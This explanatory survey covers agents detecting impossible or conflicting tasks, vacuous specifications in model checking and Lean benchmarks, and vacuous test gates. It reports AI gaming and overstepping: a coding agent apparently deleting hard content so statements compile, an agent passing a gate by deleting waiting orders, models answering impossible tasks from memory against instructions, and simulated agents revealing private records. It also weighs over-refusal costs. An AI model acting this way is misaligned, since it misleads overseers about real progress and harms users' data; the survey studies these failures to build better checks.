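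Other pairs are better evidence for planning. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro as planner and GPT-5.5 as executor, the rate was 7.3%, lower than for either model alone. With Qwen3.5-122B-A10B as planner and GPT-OSS-120B as executor, it was 2.6%. However, Cheng and colleagues ran the pairs only on the impossible tasks. A planner that rejected every request would score 0%, so these figures can't show whether the planners became better at telling impossible tasks from possible ones or just more inclined to stop.

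### How far to trust these rates

Two annotators checked 283 of the tasks labelled impossible and found that 15 (5.3%) could still be done. In eight of these, another tool could do the same job, such as a search engine in place of a dictionary. In two, the request already contained what the missing tool would have looked up. The reasons for the other five are unclear. If the same share of all the tasks labelled impossible could be done, and GPT-5.5 correctly continued on every one of them, its true error rate would be about 19% rather than 23.5%, so the mislabelled tasks would explain only a minority of its errors.

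Cheng and colleagues told every model to check first whether the available tools were sufficient and, if they weren't, to reply with "STOP" and the reason. The test therefore measures whether models detect an impossible task when asked to look for one. Agents in ordinary use get no such reminder, so they would probably go ahead with impossible tasks more often.

The instructions also forbade workarounds and answers from the model's own knowledge. Cheng and colleagues read 100 responses they had classed as correct answers to impossible tasks and found that 91 gave the answer without calling any of the required tools. They suspect that the models had memorised the benchmarks. A model can also do simple arithmetic without a calculator tool, though, and a user might be glad of the answer. Such a response breaks the rules of the test but doesn't show that the model misjudged what it could do.

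Two of the paper's counts are also puzzling. It lists 223 impossible tasks that GPT-5.5 "correctly completed", the same number on which the model continued, and the two numbers also match for the other models. An impossible task can't be correctly completed, so the list is probably mislabelled. In the main evaluation, GPT-5.5 completed only about 32 of the 165 original τ-bench tasks, yet the method was supposed to keep only tasks that all three models had completed, and it kept 107. One original task may have yielded several versions, or the models may have done better in the runs used to build the set.

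### Instructions that the screen contradicts

An agent that operates a graphical interface has no list of tools to compare with the task, so it has to look at the screen. Huang and colleagues tested conflicts within the instruction separately from conflicts between the instruction and the screen. They took screenshots and instructions from three collections of phone tasks, had language models rewrite the instructions to contain one conflict each, and had human annotators check the results. The test set has 1,800 sound instructions, 822 with an internal conflict and 874 that conflict with the screen. When an instruction has either kind of conflict, the only correct action is to end the task.

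Without any special prompt, GPT-5 chose the right action for 76.2% of the sound instructions, but it stopped for only 4.4% of the internal conflicts and 1.1% of the conflicts with the screen. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stopped for 31.5% and 11.5%, respectively. When Huang and colleagues told the models to check feasibility first, GPT-5's stopping rates rose to 50.6% and 48.4%, while its score on sound instructions stayed the same. The prompt removed nearly half of GPT-5's failures to stop, so at least those weren't due to a lack of ability. It barely affected some agents built for phones, such as AgentCPM-GUI, which stayed below 1% on both kinds of conflict.

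The scoring is strict because the agent gives only one action per item. An agent that scrolls down to look for a missing red button gets no credit, even if it would have stopped one step later.

Huang and colleagues also directly changed the models' activations (the numbers a model computes while processing an input). They recorded how activations differ between sound and conflicting instructions. When a new input's activations resemble those for conflicting instructions, their program adds a correction that makes the model more likely to end the task. With this method and the feasibility prompt, Qwen3-VL-32B stopped for 84.2% of conflicts within the instruction and 71.4% of conflicts with the screen, and did one point worse on sound instructions. The method requires access to a model's internals, which users of GPT-5 and Claude don't have.

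### Robots and false premises

A command such as "bring me the red mug" has a false premise if there is no red mug. In *Do What?*, Hsieh, Hsieh and colleagues (2025) trained a robot-control model to question such commands, and report that it "improves false premise detection accuracy by 97.56%". The figure is the difference in percentage points from an existing model, LLARVA, which detected none. LLARVA had been trained only on commands with true premises, so it had never seen a command questioned. The comparison shows that training can teach this behaviour, but not that the new method is better than other ways of teaching it.

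The test covered nine simulated tasks, with 25 episodes each. The false commands named either a plausible object that was absent or something absurd, as in "open the top elephant". The model detected all of the plausible ones and, averaged over the nine tasks, 95.6% of the absurd ones. The paper's text gives 97.78% for the absurd ones, but that is the average over both kinds. On ordinary commands the model succeeded 42.7% of the time, about as often as the baseline. In the jar-closing task, it recognised every false command but never closed the jar. The training data contained similar false commands, so the high detection rates may not carry over to the ways people actually misdescribe a room.

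Prompting a robot model to check its premises seems less effective than training it. In *ConflictVLA-Bench* (2026), which has 2,826 conflicting robot tasks, models explicitly told to check still sometimes pursued the original target.

### Conflicts that reach the tools

An agent can discover some conflicts only after it has started work. In *KC-Bench*, Lyu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 238 simulated conversations of three kinds. In the first, the user states something false about the world. In the second, a shop's customer gives an email address that matches an account and a name that doesn't. In the third, a personal assistant finds both an outdated and a current record for the same contact. The agent passes if it detects the conflict and neither reveals nor changes protected data before resolving it. Its instructions include rules, such as how to verify a customer, but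 don't warn it that anything is wrong.

No model did well on all three kinds. Gemini 3 Flash had the best score on contact records (79.7%) and the worst on false statements (7.0%). GPT-OSS-120B was the second-best model at noticing missing tools but passed only 8.5%, 11.8% and 23.0% of the three kinds, so a model that notices a missing tool evidently won't necessarily notice that two records disagree.

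In the simulation, these failures led some agents to look up or reveal a customer's private record despite the wrong name, or to send a message using an old contact's details. Lyu and colleagues point out that a real shop should block such actions with fixed permission checks that don't depend on the model's judgment.

Some of the false statements are less clear-cut. In one task, the user asks for the import tariff on sushi and says that sushi comes from Korea. Most agents calculated the tariff for Korea, which counts as a failure because sushi is Japanese. But tariffs generally depend on where goods were made, not where the dish was invented, so the agents' answer might have been what an importer needed.

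### Stopping too early and continuing too long

An agent that stops more readily will miss fewer impossible tasks but abandon more possible ones. Let p be the probability that a task is impossible, C the cost of continuing with an impossible task, and W the cost of wrongly stopping on a possible one. Continuing costs pC on average and stopping costs (1 − p)W, so the agent should stop when

p > W / (W + C)

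Suppose a needless question takes the user two minutes to answer, and a failed attempt takes ten minutes to discover and clean up. The agent should stop and ask if it thinks the task is more than 17% likely to be impossible. If a mistake would take eight hours to undo, the threshold falls to 0.4%. An agent should therefore be much quicker to stop before it deletes records than before it searches a catalogue.

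Nobody has measured how often the best pair of models wrongly stops on possible tasks, so it is unclear whether using the pair saves time overall. If 50 of 1,000 requests were impossible, then at the measured rates GPT-5.5 alone would wrongly continue on about 12 of them and the best pair on about one. Using the same time estimates as before, the pair would save users roughly 105 minutes, but 52 additional needless questions would cancel that out. The pair would therefore be worthwhile only if its rate of wrong stops on possible tasks were less than about 5.5 percentage points above GPT-5.5's. If only 10 of the 1,000 requests were impossible, the limit would be about 1 percentage point.

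Stopping also saves computation, though this is usually less important. GPT-5.5 used an average of 1,300 tokens (words or word fragments) when it stopped correctly and 6,000 when it continued. The other models used between 2.3 and 5 times as many tokens when they continued as when they stopped.

Wrong stops do become a problem when developers train agents to stop. In *VLN-NF* (2026), a robot searches a building for an object that may not be there, and giving it a "not found" action could make it give up before it had looked properly. *Learning the Boundary of Solvability* (2025), which trains models to detect unsolvable problems, penalises a model for calling a solvable problem unsolvable. It also gives the model a separate answer for solvable problems that are too hard for it. Users need that distinction because a more capable agent could do a task that was too hard for this one, but an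 impossible task has to be changed.

An agent can reduce both kinds of error by checking before it acts, since reading a page or querying a database usually takes little effort and changes nothing. It can also make wrong stops easier to correct by naming the obstacle. A user who reads "I have no payment tool" instead of "I can't do this" can supply one or point out another way to pay.

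## Whether a satisfied requirement means anything

A consistent and achievable instruction can still be empty. Engineers met this problem when they began verifying chip designs with model checkers. A model checker takes a description of a system and determines whether every run of it satisfies a given formula. If a run violates the formula, the tool prints that run for the engineer to study. If none does, most tools only report success, as Orna Kupferman and Moshe Vardi point out in *Vacuity detection in temporal model checking*. Engineers therefore had little reason to question a success, even one that came about for the wrong reason.

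One reason a requirement can pass vacuously is that its condition, or antecedent, never arises. Beatty and Bryant named this "antecedent failure" in 1994. Gurfinkel and Chechik quote a 1997 estimate by Beer and colleagues at IBM's research laboratory in Haifa that typically 20% of specifications passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design. Beer and colleagues added that these passes "always point to a real problem" in the design, the specification or the environment.

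The 20% is one company's rule of thumb about chips, and it covers only first runs, when mistakes are most common. The word "always" seems too strong. Ben-David, Copty and colleagues note in *Vacuity in practice* that engineers in some studies didn't consider every vacuous pass a problem.

### Replacing a part and checking again

A part of a formula has no effect in a system if the system still satisfies the formula no matter what replaces that part. A system satisfies a formula vacuously if at least one part has no effect.

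Trying every replacement is impossible, but Kupferman and Vardi proved that trying "true" and "false" is enough. If the part occurs only once, only one of these is needed, because one always makes the formula hardest to satisfy, and a system that satisfies that version would satisfy the formula with any other replacement. The hardest replacement is "false" for a part under an even number of negations (including none) and "true" for a part under an odd number. The condition of an implication counts as negated, since P → Q means ¬P ∨ Q.

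Take the requirement that every request eventually gets a grant:

G(request → F grant)

To test whether "grant" affects the result, the checker replaces it with "false". F false is never true, so the formula becomes G(¬request), which means that no request ever arrives. A system that never receives a request also passes this new formula, so "grant" has no effect. If any possible run contains a request, the new formula fails, which shows that "grant" matters.

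To test "request", the checker replaces it with "true" and gets GF grant, which requires grants to keep occurring forever. The arbiter that forever alternates between its users satisfies this version, so it also satisfies the original requirement vacuously. This is less worrying because every request still gets a grant.

Each test takes one more run of the model checker. *LASA* (Ankireddy, Paria and colleagues, 2025) uses the method to filter security properties that language models write for chips, and restates Kupferman and Vardi's bound on its running time. If checking a formula of length n takes time C(n), checking it for vacuity takes time on the order of n × C(n). The checker only has to test the basic statements, because if a larger part has no effect, neither does anything inside it. The example therefore needs two extra runs.

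When a part does matter, the check fails and produces a run that shows the user how the system meets the requirement. Such a run is called a witness. The counterexample to G(¬request) is a run in which a request arrives, and because the system satisfies the original formula, the same run also contains the grant. For LTL, a checker can find a witness using memory that grows polynomially with the length of the formula.

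### The backorder rules

No system can guarantee both backorder rules, but a shop may happen to obey them. To find out whether such a shop satisfies the first rule vacuously, the checker replaces "backorder" in it with "false":

G((order ∧ ¬stock) → false)

The two rules together guarantee that no order ever arrives for something out of stock, so every system that obeys both satisfies the first one vacuously. No run of such a system can be a witness for that rule.

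The second rule, G(¬backorder), is not vacuous, because replacing "backorder" with "true" gives G(false), which no system satisfies. The user's ban on backorders therefore has an effect, while the instruction to place orders on backorder has none.

### Vacuity without a system to check

A user who is about to give an agent an instruction usually has no finished system to check it against. Fisman and colleagues therefore define inherent vacuity, which depends only on the specification. Under one of their two definitions, a specification is inherently vacuous if some part of it can be replaced with anything without changing which runs are acceptable. Under the other, it is inherently vacuous if every system that satisfies it does so vacuously, even if the part that has no effect differs from system to system.

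They prove that the two definitions are equivalent. If no single part is without effect in every system that satisfies the specification, then each part matters in at least one such system. Combining these systems gives one that can start out as any of them. It satisfies the specification and every part matters in it, so not every system satisfies the specification vacuously.

The check itself is a test for contradiction. The checker takes the original specification and adds the negation of the version with the replacement. If the result is contradictory, the two versions accept the same runs, and the part has no effect. For the backorder rules, the version with the replacement forbids orders for out-of-stock goods, so its negation is

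F(order ∧ ¬stock)

This is the same formula that contradicted the two rules earlier, so that check was already a vacuity test for the first rule.

Testing every part also finds problems that have nothing to do with conditions that never arise. Fisman and colleagues give this example:

G(busy → F grant) ∧ G(¬busy → F grant)

Both conditions can occur, but together the rules require repeated grants whether or not the system is busy. Different people may have written the two rules without noticing this.

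Small mistakes can also make a formula empty. A novice might translate "if an error is signalled, it stays signalled forever" as G(error → (error U error)). But "error until error" is true at any step where there is an error, so every run satisfies the formula. The correct version is G(error → G error).

In the worst case, checking for inherent vacuity is no harder than checking for contradiction if the system controls every variable in its specification, and no harder than checking for achievability if the environment controls some of them.

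### Where the definitions disagree

The definitions of vacuity differ mainly when a statement occurs more than once. "Backorder" occurs in both rules, and the test above replaced only the first occurrence. A checker could instead treat the two rules as one formula and replace both occurrences with the same arbitrary statement. A statement that is always true would break the second rule, so "backorder" matters under this test. Every other part matters too, so the checker doesn't flag the pair.

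Some problems appear only when every occurrence changes together. One of Fisman and colleagues' examples is

(wait ∧ busy) ∨ (wait ∧ ¬busy)

This just means "wait", so "busy" has no effect, as replacing both occurrences of it shows. But if the checker replaces only the first "busy" with "false", the result is "wait ∧ ¬busy", which is stricter than the original and makes "busy" appear to matter. A thorough checker should therefore run both kinds of test.

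When several occurrences are replaced, the definition of vacuity must specify what may replace them. Syntactic vacuity, the early definition, allows only formulas about the system. Gurfinkel and Chechik explain that this lets an irrelevant change to the system alter whether a formula counts as vacuous. Consider G(p → X p), which means that once p is true it stays true, in a system that remains in a single state forever. Any statement about the system that is true now stays true, so the formula is vacuous. If somebody adds a blinking light unrelated to p, replacing p with "the light is on" makes the formula false, so it is no longer vacuous.

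Armoni and colleagues proposed trace vacuity in 2003 to avoid this. It lets the replacement be true or false in any pattern over time, even if nothing in the system behaves that way, so adding the light makes no difference. For LTL, checking for trace vacuity is in the same complexity class as ordinary model checking. Gurfinkel and Chechik extend the idea to logics that can describe choices between several possible futures, where trace vacuity has similar problems.

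Other definitions flag only conditions that never arise. They miss the arbiter that ignores requests and the rule that mentions "busy" for no reason, but their warnings are easier to understand. Ben-David and colleagues complain that some of the broader definitions require heavy computation, so an engineer may wait a long time for an uninteresting warning.

### Requirements for cars

*Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Dokhanchi, Hoxha and Fainekos, 2016) applies these checks to requirements for systems in which software controls physical equipment. The formulas it checks came from a study in which thirty people used a graphical tool to translate English requirements for a car. Twenty were from a university and had little or no experience with requirements, and ten were from industry and had some.

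Dokhanchi and colleagues checked 87 formulas and found 5 that were either contradictory or true of every run. Another 9 had a redundant part, meaning one that follows from the others, and 5 more were vacuous. The remaining 68 passed, but a formula can pass all these checks and still be a wrong translation.

One requirement was that at some point in the first 30 seconds the car's speed goes over 100 and stays there for 20 seconds. A participant wrote

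F[0,30](fast → G[0,20] fast)

where "fast" means a speed over 100 and the brackets give time windows in seconds. Every possible drive satisfies this formula. If the car is ever at 100 or below in the first 30 seconds, the implication is true at that moment because its condition is false. If the car is above 100 for the whole 30 seconds, it is above 100 for the first 20, so the implication is true at the start. Changing "implies" to "and" fixes the formula. In a separate survey of people who knew this kind of logic, one respondent made the same mistake.

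Another answer to the same task was

F[0,30] fast ∧ F[0,20] fast

The first half is redundant, because a car that goes over 100 within 20 seconds also does so within 30. Deleting it would leave the formula just as wrong, because the writer meant the 20 seconds to be how long the car stays fast. But the warning would draw the writer's attention to the right part of the formula.

A checker must also account for how the basic statements are related. If it treats "speed over 100" and "speed over 80" as independent, it can't detect that the first implies the second, and it misses any redundancy or vacuity that depends on that implication. Dokhanchi and colleagues divide the speeds into ranges that don't overlap before running the checks. Most checks were quick, but the vacuity check took about five hours for one formula and eleven for another.

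### Tests that never trigger the condition

Sometimes only running a system shows that it meets a requirement vacuously, because the situation the requirement covers never arises. Dokhanchi and colleagues examined 2,000 simulated drives of a car whose automatic transmission wasn't supposed to shift from second gear to first and back within 2.5 seconds. In 1,989 of them, the car never shifted from second gear to first, so only 11 drives tested the requirement. Two of the other three requirements were tested in even fewer drives.

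One of those two has a further problem. In English, it requires the car to exceed a speed of 80 within ten seconds and the engine speed to stay below 4,500 from then on. The formula, which comes from an earlier set of benchmarks, joins the two parts with "implies" instead of "and":

F[0,10](speed ≥ 80 → G[0,30](engine ≤ 4500))

A car that starts from rest satisfies this immediately, whatever it does afterwards, because its initial speed is below 80. So even the four drives in which the car reached 80 probably didn't test the requirement. A car already going faster than 80 could violate the formula, so it isn't inherently vacuous, and people would notice the mistake only if they considered how cars start.

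The full vacuity test is of little use on a single run. Dokhanchi and colleagues prove that if a formula contains "or" (an implication counts as one), any single run that satisfies it also satisfies a version in which some basic statement is replaced with "false". For example, if a run satisfies "p or q" because p is true, q has no effect in that run. For single runs, they therefore check only whether each implication's condition arose. The same check would suit an agent that has carried out a task once. The agent could report that it followed the refund rule but that nobody asked for a refund.

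### Contradictory assumptions in a program verifier

Certora makes a tool that proves properties of smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain. A user writes a rule with assumptions, code and assertions, and the tool tries to show that the assertions hold in every case that meets the assumptions. If no case meets the assumptions, the rule passes because there is nothing to check.

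Certora's *Rule Sanity Checks (Solana)* gives an example of a rule that assumes an amount is both at least 2 and at most 1. The rule then asserts that the amount equals 1, but any other assertion would also pass, because no amount meets both assumptions. To catch such rules, Certora's tool removes all assertions from a copy of the rule and checks whether any execution can reach the end. If none can, it marks the rule with a warning. The same warning appears when the code always crashes before the end.

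This check is quick to explain, and its warnings are hard to dispute because a rule that no case can reach is almost certainly a mistake. But it tests only whether the assumptions can all hold together. If the rule is "every request gets a grant" and the program never receives requests, executions still reach the end and the rule passes without a warning. The tool also runs the check only if the user turns it on.

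### Safeguards and false alarms

Some requirements are supposed to be vacuous, such as the building controller's rule to sound an alarm above 40 degrees. A vacuity checker will flag this rule because working cooling keeps the temperature from going that high. The user should keep the rule and can check it on a version of the system in which the cooling can fail. If the rule is still vacuous there, something is wrong.

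*A framework for ranking vacuity results* (Ben-David and Kupferman, 2013) proposes ranking the warnings by how probable the altered formula is, with the least probable first. For G(request → F grant), the two altered formulas are G(¬request) and GF grant. If one coin toss decides at every step whether there is a request, and another whether there is a grant, the probability that no request ever arrives is 0 and the probability that grants keep coming is 1. The engineer should therefore look at the G(¬request) warning first, which matches the intuition that a system without requests is more suspicious than one with plenty of grants. The ranking wouldn't help with the alarm, because a room that never exceeds 40 degrees is also improbable by this measure.

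Fisman and colleagues also advise against automatically simplifying every vacuous specification. The separate rules for busy and quiet periods may be worth keeping if the user plans to make them different later or may add a third mode. Even then, the user benefits from knowing that the two rules currently amount to one. A program that derives a system from the specification should use the simpler version, which gives a smaller system in less time.

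Automatic filters such as *LASA* discard vacuous properties. This saves engineers from reading useless formulas, but it can throw away evidence of a fault. Purandare and Somenzi point out in *Vacuum Cleaning CTL Formulae* that the problem may lie in the model of the system or its environment as well as in the property. If a wiring mistake stops a chip from ever raising a request, the vacuous pass may be the only sign of the mistake.

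### Vacuous requirements and weak ones

A requirement can also be too weak without being vacuous. Lahiri's specification for finding the common elements of two lists didn't require the result to include all of them. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies it vacuously, because the result has no elements to check. But for a correct program every part of the specification matters, so it is not inherently vacuous and would pass the checks described so far. Those checks work by replacing parts of the specification, which won't reveal that a part is missing.

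Changing the system can reveal what a specification fails to cover. *Vacuity in testing* (Ball and Kupferman, 2008) contrasts this method with changing the specification. If a system still passes after a change to the specification, some part of the specification has no effect. If a changed system still passes the original specification, the specification doesn't cover what changed. For example, the correct list program still passes when a tester alters it to leave out one common element, so the specification doesn't require the program to include every common element.

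A weak requirement can be vacuous in some environments but not others. Maoz and Ringert's weakened guarantee for the forklift includes a part about dropping off cargo, which has no effect where obstacles keep appearing but requires the forklift to keep delivering in an empty warehouse with no emergencies.

A checker can also look for weak requirements by testing whether stricter versions are still achievable. Fisman and colleagues apply this to a requirement that every request eventually gets one of two kinds of grant, G(request → F(grant₁ ∨ grant₂)). The requirement is still achievable if it demands the first kind every time, or the second kind every time. Neither change is obviously what the user wants, since each ignores one kind of grant, but the checker now has reason to ask whether one kind is enough or every request should get both.

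## Empty theorems and empty checks in AI work

A theorem with contradictory hypotheses is vacuous in the same way as the backorder rule, and it holds whatever its conclusion is. One can prove that a number equals 7, or that every map needs five colours, by assuming that the number is both negative and positive.

AI systems that do mathematics often write in Lean, a language in which a small program called the kernel checks every step of a proof. When the kernel accepts a proof, the conclusion follows from the hypotheses as written. But the kernel doesn't check whether anything satisfies those hypotheses, so it can accept a valid proof of a theorem that applies to nothing.

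### A smallest period that no word has

Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) describe such a case in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*. It comes from CombiBench, a collection of 100 combinatorics problems in Lean. The problem concerns an endless word W, made of the letters a and b, that repeats with smallest period N, where N is greater than 2ⁿ and n is at least 1. The task is to prove that at least n finite words each occur in W before an a, before a b, after an a and after a b.

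An early Lean version expressed "smallest" by requiring that no number below N is a period:

∀ N′ < N, ¬Periodic(W, N′)

In Lean the natural numbers start at 0, and every word has period 0 because shifting it by zero letters leaves it unchanged. Since N is at least 3, the hypothesis includes the case N′ = 0 and requires that 0 not be a period, which is impossible for any word. Ammanamanchi and colleagues print a model-generated proof that derives the contradiction in about ten lines without mentioning the shorter words. Requiring 0 < N′ < N fixes the problem, and later versions of CombiBench no longer contain the error.

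### An audit of five benchmarks

The example comes from an audit of five Lean benchmarks that developers use to compare theorem provers. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checkers over 13 released variants, about 10,000 problems in all, and got 4,833 findings. Most are warnings about arithmetic. In Lean, 2 − 3 is 0 for natural numbers and 2/0 is also 0, so the checkers flag every subtraction or division they can't prove safe, even though many of the flagged statements are fine.

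Only 398 findings come with a proof that something is wrong. Of these, 199 are axioms, all in one benchmark, ProverBench. These axioms are facts that a problem file assumes without proof and that a prover could simply cite. Another 79 are counterexamples, values that make the theorem false. The audit doesn't include a count of vacuous theorems among the remaining 120. Several variants are copies of the same benchmark, so one defect can count more than once.

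The checker's count of vacuous theorems is probably too low, because it looks for contradictions in the hypotheses using only Lean's automatic methods for simplification and simple arithmetic. These methods can detect a contradiction like "x < 0 and x > 0", but not one that takes harder mathematics to find.

Vacuous theorems can raise a prover's benchmark score, while false ones lower it because no prover can solve them. To measure the second effect, the audit by Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 defective statements that were unprovable as written and ran two provers on both versions. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B went from 0 solved to 3, and Kimina-Prover-8B from 0 to 2. The audit included no such experiment on vacuous theorems. The closest evidence comes from ProofNet, a set of undergraduate problems, where provers solved fewer statements after people repaired those that were too weak.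 Because the two effects can partly cancel, a benchmark with many defects may still produce a believable score.

Language models were poor at finding this kind of defect by reading. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, both with extended reasoning, looked for six types of error in 92 labelled problems. Their F1 scores were 18% and 15% for the type that includes contradictory hypotheses and other mistranslations, compared with 51% and 48% for missing or superfluous assumptions.

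### Replacing the conclusion with an arbitrary one

Mei and Douglas (2026), in *Beyond LLM Judge*, use a more direct test for theorems that have a proof. They replace the theorem's conclusion with an opaque statement, about which Lean has no information, and compile the same proof again. If it still compiles, the proof would have worked for any conclusion, most likely because the hypotheses contradict each other. The short CombiBench proof would still compile, since it reaches a contradiction without using the conclusion. The vacuity tests for specifications use the same idea.

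Mei and Douglas added the test because of a theorem about the Fresnel integral C(z), a function used in optics. They were translating a reference library of mathematical functions into Lean. According to the library, C(z) has infinitely many zeros with positive real and imaginary parts, and a formula gives the approximate position of the distant ones. The library lists these zeros by increasing absolute value, but the Lean version assumed a sequence that contains all of them and whose *real parts* strictly increase.

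One model translated the Lean statement back into English, and another compared the result with the source and returned the verdict "faithful". The proof also compiled. But when Mei and Douglas reviewed the proof, they found that no such sequence exists. The distant zeros lie closer and closer to the real axis, and swapping the real and imaginary parts of a zero gives another zero. Some zeros therefore have real parts as close to 0 as one likes, so no zero has the smallest real part and the sequence cannot have a first member.

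Restoring the library's ordering wouldn't be enough to repair the theorem. A zero and its mirror image have the same absolute value, so a sequence containing all the zeros can't have strictly increasing absolute values either. A sound version has to keep only one zero from each pair.

Mei and Douglas report that the vacuity check caught this error and that every other method they compared missed it. They built the check because of this case, so the result demonstrates the check more than it tests it. Of the 39 flags it raised on three outside collections, 13 were on statements already labelled incorrect, five were on newly discovered defects, and 21 were false alarms. Two of the collections had no finished proofs to recompile, so the check could only test whether a trivial proof was enough, and many sound statements have trivial proofs.

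The test also misses some empty theorems. It examines one proof, and a prover may reach the conclusion by ordinary reasoning, without using the contradiction between the hypotheses. That proof won't compile with a different conclusion, so the theorem passes.

A theorem can also be empty in all but one case. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe an inequality about numbers arranged in a circle, which somebody translated as a strictly increasing sequence a₀, …, aₙ whose last member equals its first. These hypotheses contradict each other for every n except 0, where the sequence has a single member. Because of that one case, an arbitrary conclusion can't be proved from the hypotheses, even though the theorem is empty for every longer sequence.

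### Attacking the assumptions of a long proof

These problems get harder to spot as formal proofs grow. *The LeBrun–Salamon Conjecture Is True in Dimensions up to 56* (Daura Serrano, Gohr and colleagues, 2026) proves part of a conjecture that a certain class of curved spaces contains only the known examples. As an extra check, AI agents formalized the main result in about 240,000 lines of Lean. Lean's library lacks much of the geometry involved, so the formal theorem takes up to 17 results from the literature as hypotheses and relies on around 500 new definitions.

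They call vacuity the most important failure that successful compilation can't exclude. It could happen because no space satisfies the definitions, or because one of the borrowed results is false as formalized, in which case the hypotheses could never be satisfied. Constructing one of the known spaces in Lean would rule out the first possibility, but they left those spaces out to save effort.

For the second, they had an agent running GPT-6-Astra test the 48 assumptions they had at the time. It spent several hours trying to find a counterexample to one of them or to prove the conjecture in the next dimension up, which they believed was out of reach. This resembles the test with an arbitrary conclusion, but the agent looks for a new proof, so it doesn't depend on the route the existing proof takes. It didn't prove the higher-dimensional case, but it found two false assumptions. One faithfully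 copied an error in the literature, and the other didn't match its source. The team repaired both, then removed most of the remaining assumptions by proving them.

An agent's failure to break the assumptions in a few hours doesn't show that they are consistent, and Daura Serrano and colleagues say that their evidence against vacuity is indirect. Still, the agent found two false statements among 48 in a specialised field, which makes it a useful reviewer. It had been told to break the assumptions, whereas the models that judged the Fresnel theorem only had to compare two texts.

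### How often models write empty statements

In *LEAN-GAP*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) had six systems translate the 1,966 exercises in a graduate algebra textbook into Lean. Claude Opus 4.7 then judged whether each file captured the exercise. The middle column shows the share of exercises for which at least one statement compiled.

| System | Compiled | Judged vacuous |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-31B | 11.9% | 1.3% |
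| GPT-5 | 44.1% | 2.2% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 21.5% | 2.3% |
| Codex (agent using GPT-5) | 95.5% | 4.6% |
| Goedel-Formalizer-V2-32B | 36.2% | 5.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 5.4% | 20.2% |

Lee and colleagues didn't calibrate the judge against experts, so the differences between systems are more meaningful than the percentages. Codex uses GPT-5 but also sees Lean's error messages and retries until the statement compiles. Its share of faithful files was higher than GPT-5's alone (51.2% versus 45.1%), but its share of vacuous ones was double. One plausible reason is that deleting the difficult content is an easy way to make a statement compile.

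Empty conclusions are more common than contradictory hypotheses, which appear in only a few of the patterns that Lee and colleagues searched for. DeepSeek's model wrote 85 theorems whose conclusion was "True", and GPT-5 wrote 12. In 14 other places, GPT-5 defined a concept as "True", which is harder to notice because the theorem that uses the concept looks normal. GPT-5's most common pattern was to claim that something exists without requiring anything of it.

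Replacing the conclusion doesn't detect these theorems, because a proof of "True" doesn't prove the new conclusion and stops compiling, as a proof of a meaningful theorem would. Trying a trivial proof detects many of them. A checker needs both tests, even though trying a trivial proof also causes false alarms.

### Reference specifications that the agents rejected

The same problem arises in programming benchmarks that rely on formal specifications. In each of CLEVER's 161 tasks, an agent writes a specification from an English description and proves it equivalent to a human-written reference specification, then writes a program and proves that the program meets the reference. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, gave every task to three agents, built on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5 respectively. An agent could report that a task was impossible if it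 gave reasons.

Claude's runs flagged 80 of the 161 references as wrong. Sosso and colleagues sent every finding to the CLEVER team, who reviewed them one by one and accepted all 80. Their review confirmed the errors, although they were judging arguments presented to them rather than searching for errors independently.

The other two agents, GPT-5.4 and Kimi, mostly agreed. One more task had a faulty helper function, which brought the number of flawed entries to 81. GPT-5.4 flagged 76 of these and 8 of the 80 sound entries, while Kimi flagged 62 flawed entries and 1 sound one. Agents can evidently find defective specifications quite reliably when the task forces them to compare the specification with another and the instructions allow them to object.

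Fewer than half of the 80 errors involve vacuity. Three references contain an "or" with one side that is trivially true, and two require that something exist when it always does. Twelve have misplaced or missing parentheses, which sometimes makes a condition empty. A larger group is too strict. Fifteen use "and" where they need "if … then". For example, if a specification says "the list isn't empty *and* the result is its largest member", no program can satisfy it when the list is empty. Another seven allow inputs for which no correct result is possible, for example because the result would have to be a list of negative length.

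Specifications that no program can meet produce another kind of vacuous success. CLEVER counts two specifications as equivalent if every program that satisfies one on all inputs also satisfies the other. If no program satisfies either, this condition holds automatically, however different the specifications are. Claude proved two such equivalences, and CLEVER's scoring accepts them. Sosso and colleagues propose comparing the specifications input by input, or requiring a program that satisfies each one.

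Proving a program correct was a weaker check on its specification than comparing that specification with another one. Claude proved its programs correct against 34 of the 81 flawed reference specifications. It succeeded with 13 of the 17 that were too weak, but only 21 of the other 64. Programs are easy to prove correct against a specification that is too weak, so the attempt gives no sign of a mistake.

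### Checks that tell an agent it has finished

Outside mathematics, an agent may work until some check passes, such as a test suite or a script that searches its output for errors. *Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) calls such a check a gate, and defines a gate as vacuous if it passes when the thing it checks is absent. Suppose an agent has to make sure that no out-of-stock order is waiting for a reply. If the gate counts the orders still waiting, the agent can pass it by deleting them.

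Bhardwaj and colleagues looked for vacuous gates in their own published catalogue of agent tasks and found 47. The abstract says the catalogue has 69 tasks, while the introduction describes a set of 57 drawn from it, so the rate is 68% or 82% if each task has one gate. Both rates are surprisingly high for code that had passed review. But one team wrote all of these gates, and they stress that the number is not evidence about other teams' gates.

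One gate meant to catch invented legal citations built its search pattern from the same list of genuine references it used to validate what it found. An invented case attributed to a law report series missing from the list didn't match the pattern, so the gate never examined it and reported no problem.

The easiest test for a vacuous gate is to run it before the agent starts. If it already passes, either the work is done or the gate doesn't require it. Benchmarks can be tested similarly, by scoring an agent that does nothing. If a benchmark compares only the final contents of a database with the correct ones, this agent passes every task where the right outcome is no change, such as a refund request that the agent should refuse. Its score is the baseline for judging real agents, just as the score of a program that always answers "conflict" is the baseline for tests of conflict detection.

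### Breaking the work on purpose

A more thorough test is to damage finished work, for example by deleting a file, emptying it or removing a record, and check whether the gate rejects it. Software testers call this mutation testing. Altering the list program exposed a weak specification in the same way.

Bhardwaj and colleagues took two precautions. The code that damages the work has no access to the gates, so it can't be skewed toward the kinds of damage they catch. The edit itself also determines whether the work counts as broken. Testers often discard changes that seem to make no difference, but if they discard every change the tests miss, they discard every failure of the tests and the measured error rate is always zero.

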